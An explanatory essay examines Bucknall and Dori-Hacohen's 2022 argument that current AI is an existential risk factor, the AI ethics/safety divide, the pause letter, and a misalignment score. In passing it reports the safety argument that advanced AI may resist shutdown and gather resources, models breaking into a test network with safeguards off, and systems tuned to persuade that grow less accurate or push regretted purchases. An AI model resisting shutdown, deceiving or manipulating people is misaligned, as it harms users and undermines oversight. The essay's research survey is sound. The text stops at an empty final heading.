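# Shiri Dori-Hacohen on linking AI ethics and existential risk

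## Who is Shiri Dori-Hacohen, and what divides AI ethics from AI safety?

Shiri Dori-Hacohen is a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut who studies misinformation and online controversy. In 2022 she published *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* with Benjamin Bucknall, then a research intern at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued that AI already in use can make human extinction or permanent collapse more likely, even without a machine as capable as a person.

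The claim matters to two groups of researchers who mostly work apart. AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms AI does now, such as bias, surveillance and misinformation. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, though the name now mainly refers to the community worried about catastrophe from advanced AI. People in each group have accused the other of missing the real danger. If Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right, the two groups are at least partly working on the same problem.

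### From online controversy to catastrophe

In much of her early research, Dori-Hacohen studied whether computers can detect controversial topics. Her University of Connecticut profile lists work on detecting controversy on the open web and in Wikipedia, much of it written with James Allan, and a patent on the same subject. This research is in information retrieval, the branch of computer science behind search engines.

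She turned it into a business in 2016 by founding Automated Controversy Detection, or AuCoDe, a spin-off from the University of Massachusetts. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) put more than $1 million into the company. One NSF award, worth $742,421, paid for a controversy signal that banks and investors could use to limit their exposure to risk. Dori-Hacohen moved to Connecticut in August 2021 and stepped down as chief executive, but stayed on as chief scientific officer and chair of the board, according to UConn Today's *Dori-Hacohen joining UConn School of Engineering* (2021).

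She directs the Reducing Information Ecosystem Threats (RIET) Lab at Connecticut. An information ecosystem here means the people, platforms and algorithms through which a society produces, spreads and judges information. The lab studies disinformation, "weaponized controversy", botnets and the erosion of trust, and has a project on bias in medical information, which clearly belongs to AI ethics. Her profile on Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, also lists the "sociotechnical AI alignment problem", which is roughly how to keep the goals of AI systems compatible with those of the people and institutions around them.

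A two-page position paper from Dori-Hacohen's AuCoDe years suggests why someone with her background would write about the end of civilisation. *Restoring Healthy Online Discourse by Detecting and Reducing Controversy, Misinformation, and Toxicity* (Dori-Hacohen, Sung and colleagues, 2021) describes how online discourse deteriorates in stages. Malicious actors, and platforms that try to maximise the time users spend online, amplify strong negative emotions, and users become polarised. Disinformation campaigns feed them falsehoods and wear down their trust in institutions and each other. People then grow afraid to voice views that differ from those of their own community, which further narrows the range of opinion anyone hears. Dori-Hacohen, who had worked at both Google and Facebook, and her colleagues add that companies that live on advertising have little incentive to fix any of this.

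The paper mostly cites these effects rather than measuring them, and it does not mention human extinction. It does state that misinformation led to preventable deaths during COVID-19. A society that cannot agree on what is happening will handle a pandemic badly, and presumably a nuclear crisis or a rapidly warming climate too. This is an inference from her work, and she does not make the argument in that paper. When her lab joined a misinformation project with the nonprofit Meedan, she called the threats "far beyond the capacity of any individual organization to make a dent in".

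### Existential risk, risk factors and near-term AI

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that a badly informed society could lead to catastrophe, and they take their main concepts from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a lasting dystopia, even if nobody dies in it.

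An existential risk factor is a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens our ability to respond to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. The standard example is a great power war, meaning one between powerful, technologically advanced nations. Humanity might well survive such a war, but the fighting could push the countries involved to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to fund the invention of worse ones.

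Ord took the idea from public health. Epidemiologists can sort deaths by disease, but they can also estimate how many deaths would be prevented if nobody smoked, even though smoking is not a disease. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six, and has suggested that removing the threat of great power war might cut that total by as much as a tenth, which would be more than one percentage point. These numbers are guesses, but they show how the concept can be used to compare a social condition with an asteroid or a virus on a single scale.

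The third definition comes from the researcher Seth Baum, who defines near-term AI as AI that already exists or that people are developing with a clear path to deployment. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, which most writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), and mid-term AI falls loosely in between. These terms sort AI by the state of the technology, so near-term AI can have effects that last for centuries, and the whole argument of the 2022 paper depends on that possibility.

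### What each side studies, and what it suspects

The mathematician Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, says the fields differ mostly in emphasis. AI ethics deals with issues raised by present technology, such as biased decisions, deepfakes, loss of privacy, intellectual property and the carbon footprint of training. Its computer science branch is often called FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Its evidence tends to come from systems in use. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, for example, cites face-analysis software with unequal error rates and a health-care algorithm that referred Black patients less often than it should have.

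AI safety, as Häggström describes it, is mainly about what happens once AI becomes capable enough to compete with humanity for control. The argument is that such a system may acquire goals its makers did not intend, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources. Nobody can study a takeover that has not happened, so the argument is based on theory and on extrapolation from the behaviour of current models. Häggström thinks it is strong enough that ignoring it would be foolish, and he says his sympathies are with the safety side.

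*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes stereotypes of what the two camps hold against each other, then tries to dismantle them. The subject was sensitive enough that the essay withholds some references and thanks no one by name. In the stereotypes, ethics researchers complain that safety researchers belittle their expertise and absorb money, students and political access. They also doubt the science, saying that safety advocates seldom explain how AI would cause extinction, and that some of the loudest warnings come from elites who are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everybody else does first. Safety researchers complain that ethicists dismiss uncontrollable AI without sound arguments, mock language models as "spicy autocorrect" and treat concern about extinction as racism or eugenics in disguise. To someone who expects a loss of control, working only on present harms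 can look futile.

Some of the divide is a difference in manners. The essay reports anecdotes of safety people going to ethics conferences and asking why researchers there dismissed the risk of rogue AI. The questioners may have thought they were just being direct, but the ethics researchers felt interrogated.

Much of the divide between AI ethics and AI safety comes from a disagreement about facts. The essay identifies the probability of out-of-control AI as arguably the main difference, and Häggström also treats whether existential risk is real as the core issue. I don't think this disagreement explains the whole divide, because a person could find rogue AI quite likely and still object to who funds the research and whose injuries the researchers count.

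Silva presses that objection, arguing that the definition of safety determines "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias", and that harm to Black people is treated as bias however severe it is. She quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that the other issues cease to matter once everyone is extinct. Tegmark's reply is valid but limited, and replies like it persuade ethics researchers that their work will always come second.

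Häggström expected the two sides to be equally eager to silence each other, but found that calls for the other camp to step back come overwhelmingly from the ethics side. This need not make ethicists the aggressors, since a group that believes it is losing the contest for money and attention has more reason to complain. Whether ethics is losing is an empirical question, because publicity for one field could enlarge the audience for both. Häggström cites two early studies that tentatively support this possibility, though he considers neither conclusive. One found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew during 2023, after a surge of media coverage of extinction risk. The other found that people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of work on ethics problems.

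"Near-term versus long-term" is a poor name for the divide. Häggström wants to drop it because many forecasts of transformative AI had shrunk from decades to single-digit years by 2024, and calling something "long-term" when leading experts expect it within the decade is confusing. "Near-term" is also misleading, because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future. Several of the disputes have nothing to do with timing, such as whether a theoretical argument counts as evidence, or whether technology companies profit from talk of extinction. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* gives some reasons to think they do: such talk makes their products sound powerful, which helps with investors and recruits, and it can tilt regulation in their favour.

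### How large the split is

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the division by looking at who writes papers with whom. They filtered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checked the results with a language model. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 mixed. They then built a network linking authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

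In that network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. So the separation is real, though the difference from the shuffled labels is not enormous.

Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 5% of authors sat on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields, which they read as a sign that contact depends on a few brokers. This figure needs care, because the share was still 86.4% when the labels were shuffled. Nearly all of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people link many others, and very little comes from the division between ethics and safety. The paper also complicates the picture of two separate camps, since 51%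 of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. Co-authorship also cannot show who reads whom.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at the text of the papers instead. They had a language model score 3,555 papers, about half from each field, on how far each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They class 95.4% as disengaged. Only 59 papers did what they call critical bridging, which means facing the disagreements while looking for shared problems. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other side outright (1.48% against 0.34%), which fits Häggström's impression, but this was rare in both fields. "Disengaged" probably sounds worse than it is, because a paper on error rates in face recognition may have no occasion to discuss rogue AI, yet it is classed with papers whose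 authors refuse to.

Silva's count from November 2026 is the newest and covers 69,290 papers at ten conferences. In 2020 only 0.5% of the papers these conferences accepted were about safety. By 2025 the share was 6.4%, slightly more than the 6.0% for ethics. The two fields also rely on different evidence, with about 1% of safety papers studying people, compared with roughly a tenth of ethics papers. Silva defines safety much more narrowly than Roytburg and Miller do, so their totals differ. Even under that definition, only 28 of 2,182 safety papers were mainly about AI control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most published safety research is about the inner workings and training of models, or attacks on them. The argument about extinction seems to take place largely in open letters, blog posts and funding decisions.

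### Two earlier attempts to close the gap

People were trying to reconcile the fields well before anyone had counted the papers. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) called the perceived disconnect a mistake. They argued that researchers with long-term worries should care about the short term because today's policies, research directions and collaborations could shape later outcomes. They also argued that researchers with short-term worries could use the long-term researchers' forecasting and contingency planning.

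This bargain between researchers is sensible, but it would make sense even if biased algorithms and online misinformation had no effect on the odds of catastrophe, because good habits of regulation might carry over from one problem to the next. Showing that the harms themselves are connected would require explaining how one leads to the other.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) split the near/long-term distinction into four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its impacts are, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree. They argued that people talk past one another when they conflate these questions. For example, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned about superintelligence, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend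 on superintelligence arriving soon.

Separating the first two questions also shows that the long-term impacts of current AI are neglected. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed much of their own research near this area. They asked how injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate might irreversibly affect inequality, and how applications that need large amounts of data might eventually affect privacy norms. They did not explain how either could happen, which was not the purpose of their paper. They also noticed that the most extreme problems tend to be the least certain and least understood, a trade-off that may drive much of the dispute.

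A causal account could ease that trade-off. It would start with a documented effect of AI and trace it step by step towards a recognised source of existential risk, so that critics could dispute a particular step instead of attacking the other side's motives. The early steps might be well supported and the later ones speculative, so confidence in the early steps would not justify confidence in the later ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen set out to give such an account.

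## How could AI already in use raise existential risk?

In their 2022 paper, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen hypothesise that AI can add to existential risk without AGI. Their first premise is that AI already changes the balance of power between governments, companies and citizens, as well as what information people see. Their second is that these changes make recognised existential catastrophes more likely or weaken our ability to respond to them. They call the paper a first step.

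The project had roots in both AI ethics and existential risk research. Bucknall did the work during his internship at the Existential Risk Observatory, and an organisation called AI Safety Support put him in touch with Dori-Hacohen. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen summarised the argument in a few workshop slides, *Near-term Artificial Intelligence as an Existential Risk Factor*, and published the full version at a conference on AI, ethics and society. He was the corresponding author and she was the senior corresponding author.

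Few people would dispute the first premise. By 2021, more than 2,000 US police departments had partnerships with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. That year, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site while it fought a law that would have made platforms pay for news. The second premise is much harder to establish, because a technology can change society a great deal while barely changing the odds of extinction.

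### The diagram and its seven kinds of link

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen support the second premise with a diagram. Arrows run from current and near-term AI to the things it affects: cybersecurity, social media, and states' relations with each other, with corporations and with their citizens. More arrows run from these to six sources of existential risk: nuclear weapons, pandemics and biotechnology, environmental damage, natural disasters, unaligned AGI and a stable repressive regime. A box in the middle holds general risk factors, such as compromised political decision-making, that would make almost any catastrophe harder to handle. The arrows' colours distinguish seven kinds of causal link.

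Two of the links between current AI and existential risk arise from tension between states. The first is an AI arms race, in which governments that fear falling behind may skip safety precautions, raising the risk from unaligned AGI, and may divert money and attention from other dangers. The second is great power war, which is linked to nuclear and biological risk. The authors note that a widespread belief in a race could help start one, regardless of what the rival is actually doing.

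Malicious use links AI directly to biological risk, since someone could use AI to help design a dangerous pathogen. The authors admitted in 2022 that this was speculative, but cited AI's success at predicting how proteins fold as a sign of what might follow. They also counted targeted disinformation as malicious use. Defences against biological weapons were weak, and they repeated Ord's comparison that the UN's Biological Weapons Convention ran on $1.4 million a year, less than an average McDonald's restaurant.

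Training large models emits carbon, which contributes to climate change. Face recognition and predictive policing give a government more knowledge of its citizens and more power over them, which could help a repressive regime become impossible to overthrow. Technology companies may also become rich enough that their lobbying distorts the political decisions needed to respond to any danger.

The remaining link, and the one closest to Dori-Hacohen's own research, is changed collective behaviour. Social media can make it harder for the public to agree that a danger exists and to act on it together. This directly affects how societies respond to pandemics and climate change, and it affects politics in general.

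### From a news feed to a failed pandemic response

The path from social media to a pandemic begins with recommendation systems built to maximise engagement, which Dori-Hacohen and her colleagues described in 2021 as degrading online discourse by amplifying anger and polarising users. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add a feedback loop, because the same systems show people more of what they already believe. Misinformation spreads more easily among polarised users, and people who want to spread it can exploit the systems. Before the 2016 US election, for example, Russia's Internet Research Agency used features of Facebook's feed to gather large groups of like-minded users, then gradually primed them for disinformation.

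In a pandemic, quarantine, masks and mass vaccination work only if most people cooperate, which depends partly on their trust in the authorities asking for it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to waves of misinformation and anti-vaccination conspiracy theories during COVID-19, and argue that a more dangerous disease would leave much less room for this kind of failure.

The early steps are plausible and partly documented, though it is difficult to separate the algorithm's effect from that of the people using it. The last step has the least support. COVID-19 killed millions of people without coming near to ending civilisation, so the disease would have to be far worse, but its outcome would still have to depend on public behaviour. Civilisation would survive a mild enough disease however badly people behaved, and good information might not save anyone from one that is lethal and contagious enough.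 The path is possible, but it matters only for pandemics between these extremes, and nobody knows how wide that range is. People may also be harder to mislead about a disease that is visibly killing their neighbours, though fear could instead turn them against doctors.

### What the authors concede, and how they rank the links

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say they do not assess whether AI raises or lowers existential risk overall. They accept that AI could help people devise and coordinate responses to the dangers they describe, but they leave out most of these benefits. This is a large omission, since surveillance that could entrench a dictator might also catch someone building a pathogen, and AI that helps a terrorist with biology could also help a vaccine laboratory. The diagram shows ways AI could make things worse, but AI could still make humanity safer on balance.

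They also compare the links, while warning that such comparisons are "speculative at best". They rank relations between states highest because, by their count, tension between states affects five of the six sources of risk, through an arms race or through nuclear and biological weapons. They rank relations between states and citizens near the bottom because these lead only to the repressive regime.

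Counting arrows is a weak way to rank risks because, as the authors acknowledge, the size of each effect matters. The count is also a little odd, since they describe direct links from tension between states to only three sources: nuclear weapons, biological weapons and unaligned AGI. The other two arrows presumably reflect the general problem of diverted resources. But social media also contribute to a general problem, compromised political decision-making, so by the same method they should have about as many arrows. A single arrow can also matter more than five. A permanent global tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so someone who thought AI surveillance made one fairly likely would rank relations between states and citizens first.

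The reasons to worry about relations between states are stronger. By Ord's estimates, the threat of great power war may add more existential risk than most individual sources do. AI would be responsible for only part of that threat, but a modest share of a large risk factor could add more risk than the whole of a small one.

### How much risk could a risk factor add?

A risk factor multiplies a risk that already exists, so the amount it adds depends heavily on the size of that risk:

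added risk = baseline risk × (multiplier − 1)

Invented numbers can illustrate the pandemic path. Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of a pandemic in which the survival of civilisation depends on how the public behaves, and that 10% of such pandemics would end in permanent collapse even with a reasonably well-informed public. The baseline risk is then 10% of 1%, or 0.1%. If AI-driven misinformation raised the chance of collapse in such a pandemic from 10% to 12%, it would multiply the risk by 1.2, bringing it to 0.12%. AI would have added 0.02 percentage points, or one chance in 5,000.

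Ord puts the risk from unaligned AI this century at one in ten. That is 500 times the added risk in the example, even though the example assumes quite a strong effect, with misinformation making collapse a fifth more likely.

The answer changes greatly with other numbers. All the increases and baselines in the table below are invented, except the baseline in the last row, which is Ord's estimate for unaligned AI.

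| Baseline risk | Increase due to AI | Added risk (percentage points) | How many times larger Ord's one in ten is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | a fifth | 0.02 | 500 |
| 0.1% | doubled | 0.1 | 100 |
| 3% | a fifth | 0.6 | about 17 |
| 10% (unaligned AI) | a fifth | 2 | 5 |

The last row is a problem for the 2022 paper's argument. If Ord is roughly right, the arms race link to unaligned AGI could easily add more risk than the pandemic and climate links combined. Today's AI would still do harm by setting off the race, but the resulting catastrophe would be the one that AI safety researchers already worry about, and the part of the argument that doesn't involve AGI would account for less of the risk.

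Many people think Ord's estimate is far too high. Someone who put the risk from unaligned AI at one in 5,000 would consider it exactly as dangerous as the misinformation in the example. The risks from several paths could also add up, and a general risk factor would raise many baseline risks at once. So the calculation doesn't show that the links are small, only that a critic can accept every arrow in the diagram and still believe that nearly all the risk comes from elsewhere.

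### Whether expected value rescues the argument

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen anticipate the objection that the probabilities are small. Following Nick Bostrom, they argue that an enormous loss has a high expected loss even when it is very unlikely, so reducing its probability even slightly can be very valuable. In the invented example, a one in 5,000 chance of losing all eight billion people alive today comes to 1.6 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

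This is a good reply to someone who wants to ignore the problem, but a weak one to someone who thinks rogue AI matters more. The stakes are the same for both risks, so Ord's risk is still 500 times larger. To deserve equal priority on grounds of extinction alone, work on misinformation would have to remove a 500 times larger fraction of its risk for the same money. This is conceivable, since nobody has a proven method for aligning a superintelligent machine, but it needs an argument about what can be done and at what cost, which the 2022 paper does not give.

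Another problem with the reply is that it applies to much more than AI. Corruption and bad schools weaken a society's response to catastrophe, so they count as existential risk factors under the same definition, and multiplying their effect by the value of the whole future makes them enormously important too. Without some estimate of how much each factor raises the risk, expected value gives no reason to single out AI from the many others.

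Because the authors leave out AI's benefits, they cannot say whether its overall expected effect on existential risk is good or bad. This omission matters less when judging particular remedies. A platform can change what its recommendation system rewards without giving up AI in vaccine research, so reducing a particular harm can be justified even if AI as a whole lowers the risk. Reducing misinformation would also save lives in ordinary epidemics, which is probably a stronger reason to work on it than any number in the table.

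### Cyberattacks after 2022

The paper's claims about cybersecurity have aged worst, mainly because they were too cautious. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thought AI would probably favour attackers over defenders, but they did not treat cyberattack as a primary risk factor for any catastrophe. In the diagram, cyberattack adds to risk only by straining relations between states.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests AI models on simulated company networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12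 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small and had automated protection, but no security team was responding to the intrusion. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, the models had to do original security research to get in, which AISI had not seen on its earlier test networks.

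In late November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had also observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks on real organisations since September. The attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, and AI makes them faster and more persistent. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes an NCSC official's argument that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, which supports the authors' guess about the balance between attack and defence.

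But anyone with a few hundred dollars and a capable model could now contribute to the danger, so it no longer depends on rivalry between states. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. An attack that shut down hospitals or the power grid during a pandemic would act as a risk factor by weakening the response, so the diagram could use an arrow from cybersecurity to the general risk factors. The strength of that link is unclear, because societies recover from power cuts, and AISI's results measure the ability to break into a network, not the harm that would follow.

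These models count as near-term AI under Baum's definition because they already exist, but they are very different from the recommendation systems and face recognition that the authors mostly wrote about in 2022. Their success supports the claim that AI can be dangerous without being AGI, but it provides little evidence about whether a news feed can help to end civilisation.

### Persuasion and misinformation

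Some of the best recent evidence on AI and belief comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Additional training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and different prompting by up to 27%. Personalising the message or using a larger model mattered less. Where training and prompting made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

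This resembles the problem Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe in social media, where a developer optimises a system for something other than truth and makes it less truthful as a result. It makes the early part of their path more credible and extends it to a technology they hardly discuss, but it provides little evidence about the later part. The participants had agreed to take part in an experiment, and changing someone's opinion on a political issue is very different from making them refuse a vaccine in an emergency. A health agency could also use a persuasive chatbot to argue people out of a myth about vaccines, so the net effect remains unknown here too.

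### Energy use, and a mistaken carbon figure

The 2022 paper states that training a single language model produces 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, citing *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). That source gives a similar figure, 626,155 pounds (about 284,000 kilograms), but for a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries a huge number of designs to find a better one. For training one large Transformer, the standard design at the time, Strubell and colleagues estimate 192 pounds (about 87 kilograms). The 2022 paper's figure is more than 3,000 times that estimate.

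Even the estimate for the search was wrong. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, calculated that the search emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than estimated. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search used full-size tasks, but the researchers had used small ones to save time and money. Google's data centre was also more efficient than average. Most of Patterson's team worked at Google, which had run the search, so they had an interest in the answer, but they also had the measurements. They complained that the popular press had already mistaken the emissions from the search for those from training one model. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen published the same mistake more than a year after the correction came out.

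The mistake weakens the argument less than one might expect, because models grew so quickly. Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the disputed figure. That is still only about as much as three round trips by a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. They also cite industry estimates that 80–90% of machine learning work is running finished models, so the emissions from training one model were never a good measure of AI's effect on the climate.

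Total electricity use is a better one. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (*AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, Enlit World, April 2026). In November 2026, the agency projected that this would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable, November 2026).

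If all that electricity were as carbon-intensive as the US average in 2020, which Patterson and colleagues give as 0.429 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the world's data centres would emit about 430 million tonnes a year by 2030. That is serious pollution, but it is a little under 1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and AI is responsible for only part of it. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at about one in 1,000 this century. If that risk rose in proportion to emissions, which is a crude assumption, a 1% share of emissions would account for a risk of one in 100,000.

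## What has she said and done since 2022?

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's 2022 paper reached a much larger audience in March 2023, though not in a way that pleased Dori-Hacohen. The Future of Life Institute cited it in the first footnote of an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In the letter, the institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, and the institute counted 27,565 signatures by early May.

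### The pause letter

The footnote belongs to the letter's opening sentence, in which the institute claims that research has shown AI with "human-competitive intelligence" to be potentially very dangerous for humanity. The footnote lists twelve works, several of which, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, are about machines far more capable than any that existed in 2023. The 2022 paper had a different main point, which Dori-Hacohen repeated in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks."

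The paper is consistent with the sentence that cites it. If a news feed can raise existential risk, a more capable system presumably can too, and the paper lists unaligned AGI among its six sources of risk. But it is an odd choice of evidence for that sentence, because most of the paper concerns systems that nobody would call human-competitive. Someone who knew the paper only from the footnote would get the wrong idea of where she thought the danger began. The proposed pause on training very large models also fits the paper poorly, since it would have left Facebook's feed and police face recognition unchanged.

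Dori-Hacohen and the institute had some common ground. The institute asked whether people should let machines fill their information channels with "propaganda and untruth", called the competition between AI labs an "out-of-control race", and wanted watermarks to help people recognise synthetic content. Dori-Hacohen may have had passages like these in mind when she told Reuters that she agreed with some of the letter, but the evidence for that remark is weaker than for her quotations. It appears in BusinessWorld's version of the story, where she objects to the way the letter cited her work. The corrected version on Reuters' own site omits it and has her objecting to the letter mentioning her work at all. The correction notice only concerns how much money the Musk Foundation gives the institute, so it gives no reason to think she took the remark back. Neither version lists the points she agreed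 with.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied to the critics that "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", and not the whole letter. That is a fair answer to anyone who thought the institute had enlisted her as a supporter, but it answers her actual complaint less well, because the sentence ties the risk to human-competitive AI, and she had just explained that the risk doesn't depend on it. She could probably have accepted the sentence as literally true and still disliked being cited as evidence for it. Her Qwoted profile lists the citation among her credits.

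She also told Reuters that some risks are very important without being existential, and that they don't get the same "Hollywood-level attention". Her remark suggests she thinks misinformation would matter even if it couldn't help to kill everyone. A reader might not gather this from the 2022 paper, which concentrates on harms that might end in catastrophe.

She was most critical of Musk, calling it "pretty rich" that he had signed a letter warning about propaganda when misinformation on Twitter had reportedly risen after he bought it. Twitter was also about to start charging researchers for access to its data, which she said had already affected her lab: "We're operating with one hand tied behind our back." This is also a practical problem for her argument that social media could lead to a failed emergency response, because the argument needs evidence about how falsehoods spread, and the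 platforms own much of that evidence.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dori-Hacohen's name is listed under "AI Scientists". An archived copy of the page shows it there on 31 May, so she was among the early signatories. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

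She could support the statement without having come round to the view behind the pause letter. The statement proposes no pause or other policy, and it doesn't mention AGI or human-level intelligence. Read literally, "extinction from AI" could include a nuclear war that AI helped to start, which is the kind of catastrophe she and Bucknall had written about.

In its press release, the Center describes the risk more narrowly, as coming from "advanced, future AI systems", though it also calls for action on harms that people already suffer, including misinformation. Signatories signed only the sentence.

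Her objection in March and her signature in May show that she considers extinction from AI a serious enough danger to be a global priority, and that she doesn't want people to assume the danger starts with human-level machines. They don't show how likely she thinks extinction is, whether she worries much about an AI that escapes human control, or whether she would support a pause. Her signature wasn't unusual for someone who works in both fields. Jess Whittlestone, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who have all written about bridging the divide, signed too.

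### A score for misalignment

Her main technical contribution since 2022 is a way to measure how misaligned a group of people and machines is. Aidan Kierans, a PhD student at UConn, wrote an early version of the paper with Hananel Hazan and Dori-Hacohen. It won the AI Risk Analysis Award at a safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. UConn (2023) announced the award three weeks before the pause letter. The award in her Qwoted biography was therefore for this paper, not the one on existential risk. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) presents the full model and appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025.

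Kierans and colleagues object to the way AI safety researchers often discuss whether an AI system is aligned with its user or with humanity as a whole. They argue that humanity isn't aligned with itself, so a system that serves its owner perfectly may work against the owner's customers. They therefore ask "with whom are agents aligned or misaligned, and on what areas?"

The mathematics comes from Dori-Hacohen's research on controversy. In 2017 she, James Allan and their colleague Jang published a model of how much of a population disagrees about a topic. The new model replaces opinions with goals and counts AI systems as members of the population. It also scores each "problem area" separately, so two agents can be allies in one area and opponents in another.

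In a single problem area, the misalignment score is the probability that two agents picked at random hold incompatible goals. For two goals that rule each other out, the formula is:

misalignment = (2 × agents with goal A × agents with goal B) ÷ (all agents × (all agents − 1))

With more goals, the top of the fraction adds up the same product for every pair of goals.

Suppose six of ten agents want a platform to rank posts by engagement, four want it to rank them by accuracy, and it can't do both. There are 90 ways to pick one agent and then another. In 48 of them the two disagree (6 × 4, doubled because either side can come first), so the score is 48/90, or about 0.53. Other splits give these scores:

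| Agents | Split between two incompatible goals | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 6 to 4 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 5 to 5 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 500 to 500 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 999 to 1 | 0.002 |

Some of these scores are above one half, which Kierans and colleagues give as the maximum when a group is split evenly between two goals. One half is actually the value that the score approaches as the group gets larger. In a small group the score is higher, because the first agent picked can't be picked again, which makes the second noticeably more likely to hold the other goal.

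Goals can also conflict partly. Each pair of goals has a conflict value between 0 and 1, so a value of 0.5 would halve the score in the example to 0.27. Each agent also gives every problem area a weight between 0 and 1 for how much they care about it. The model multiplies two agents' conflict value by the geometric mean of their weights (the square root of their product). The overall score is the average across problem areas.

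One of the paper's two case studies has three agents: a shopper, a retailer, and the retailer's recommendation system, whose goal is to maximise the value of each purchase. When the shopper orders groceries, the three agents' goals are roughly compatible and the score is 0.09. Late at night, the system persuades the same shopper to buy clearance holiday items, which the shopper regrets and returns, and the score is 0.42. The average is 0.26. The system is slightly misaligned even with the retailer that runs it, and it is useful that the model can represent this. Kierans and colleagues say the scores match their intuition, but they chose the conflict values themselves, so the match is a weak test of the model.

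Kierans and colleagues simulated populations of up to 1,000 agents, varying the goals, the weights and the amount of conflict. Misalignment rose with the number of incompatible goals, approaching two thirds for three goals and three quarters for four, and was highest when agents were evenly divided. With random goals, scores varied a lot in small groups but were stable in large ones. Nearly all of these results follow from the formula, so the simulations show that the model gives sensible results but are not evidence about how real people and AI systems come into conflict.

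### What the score leaves out

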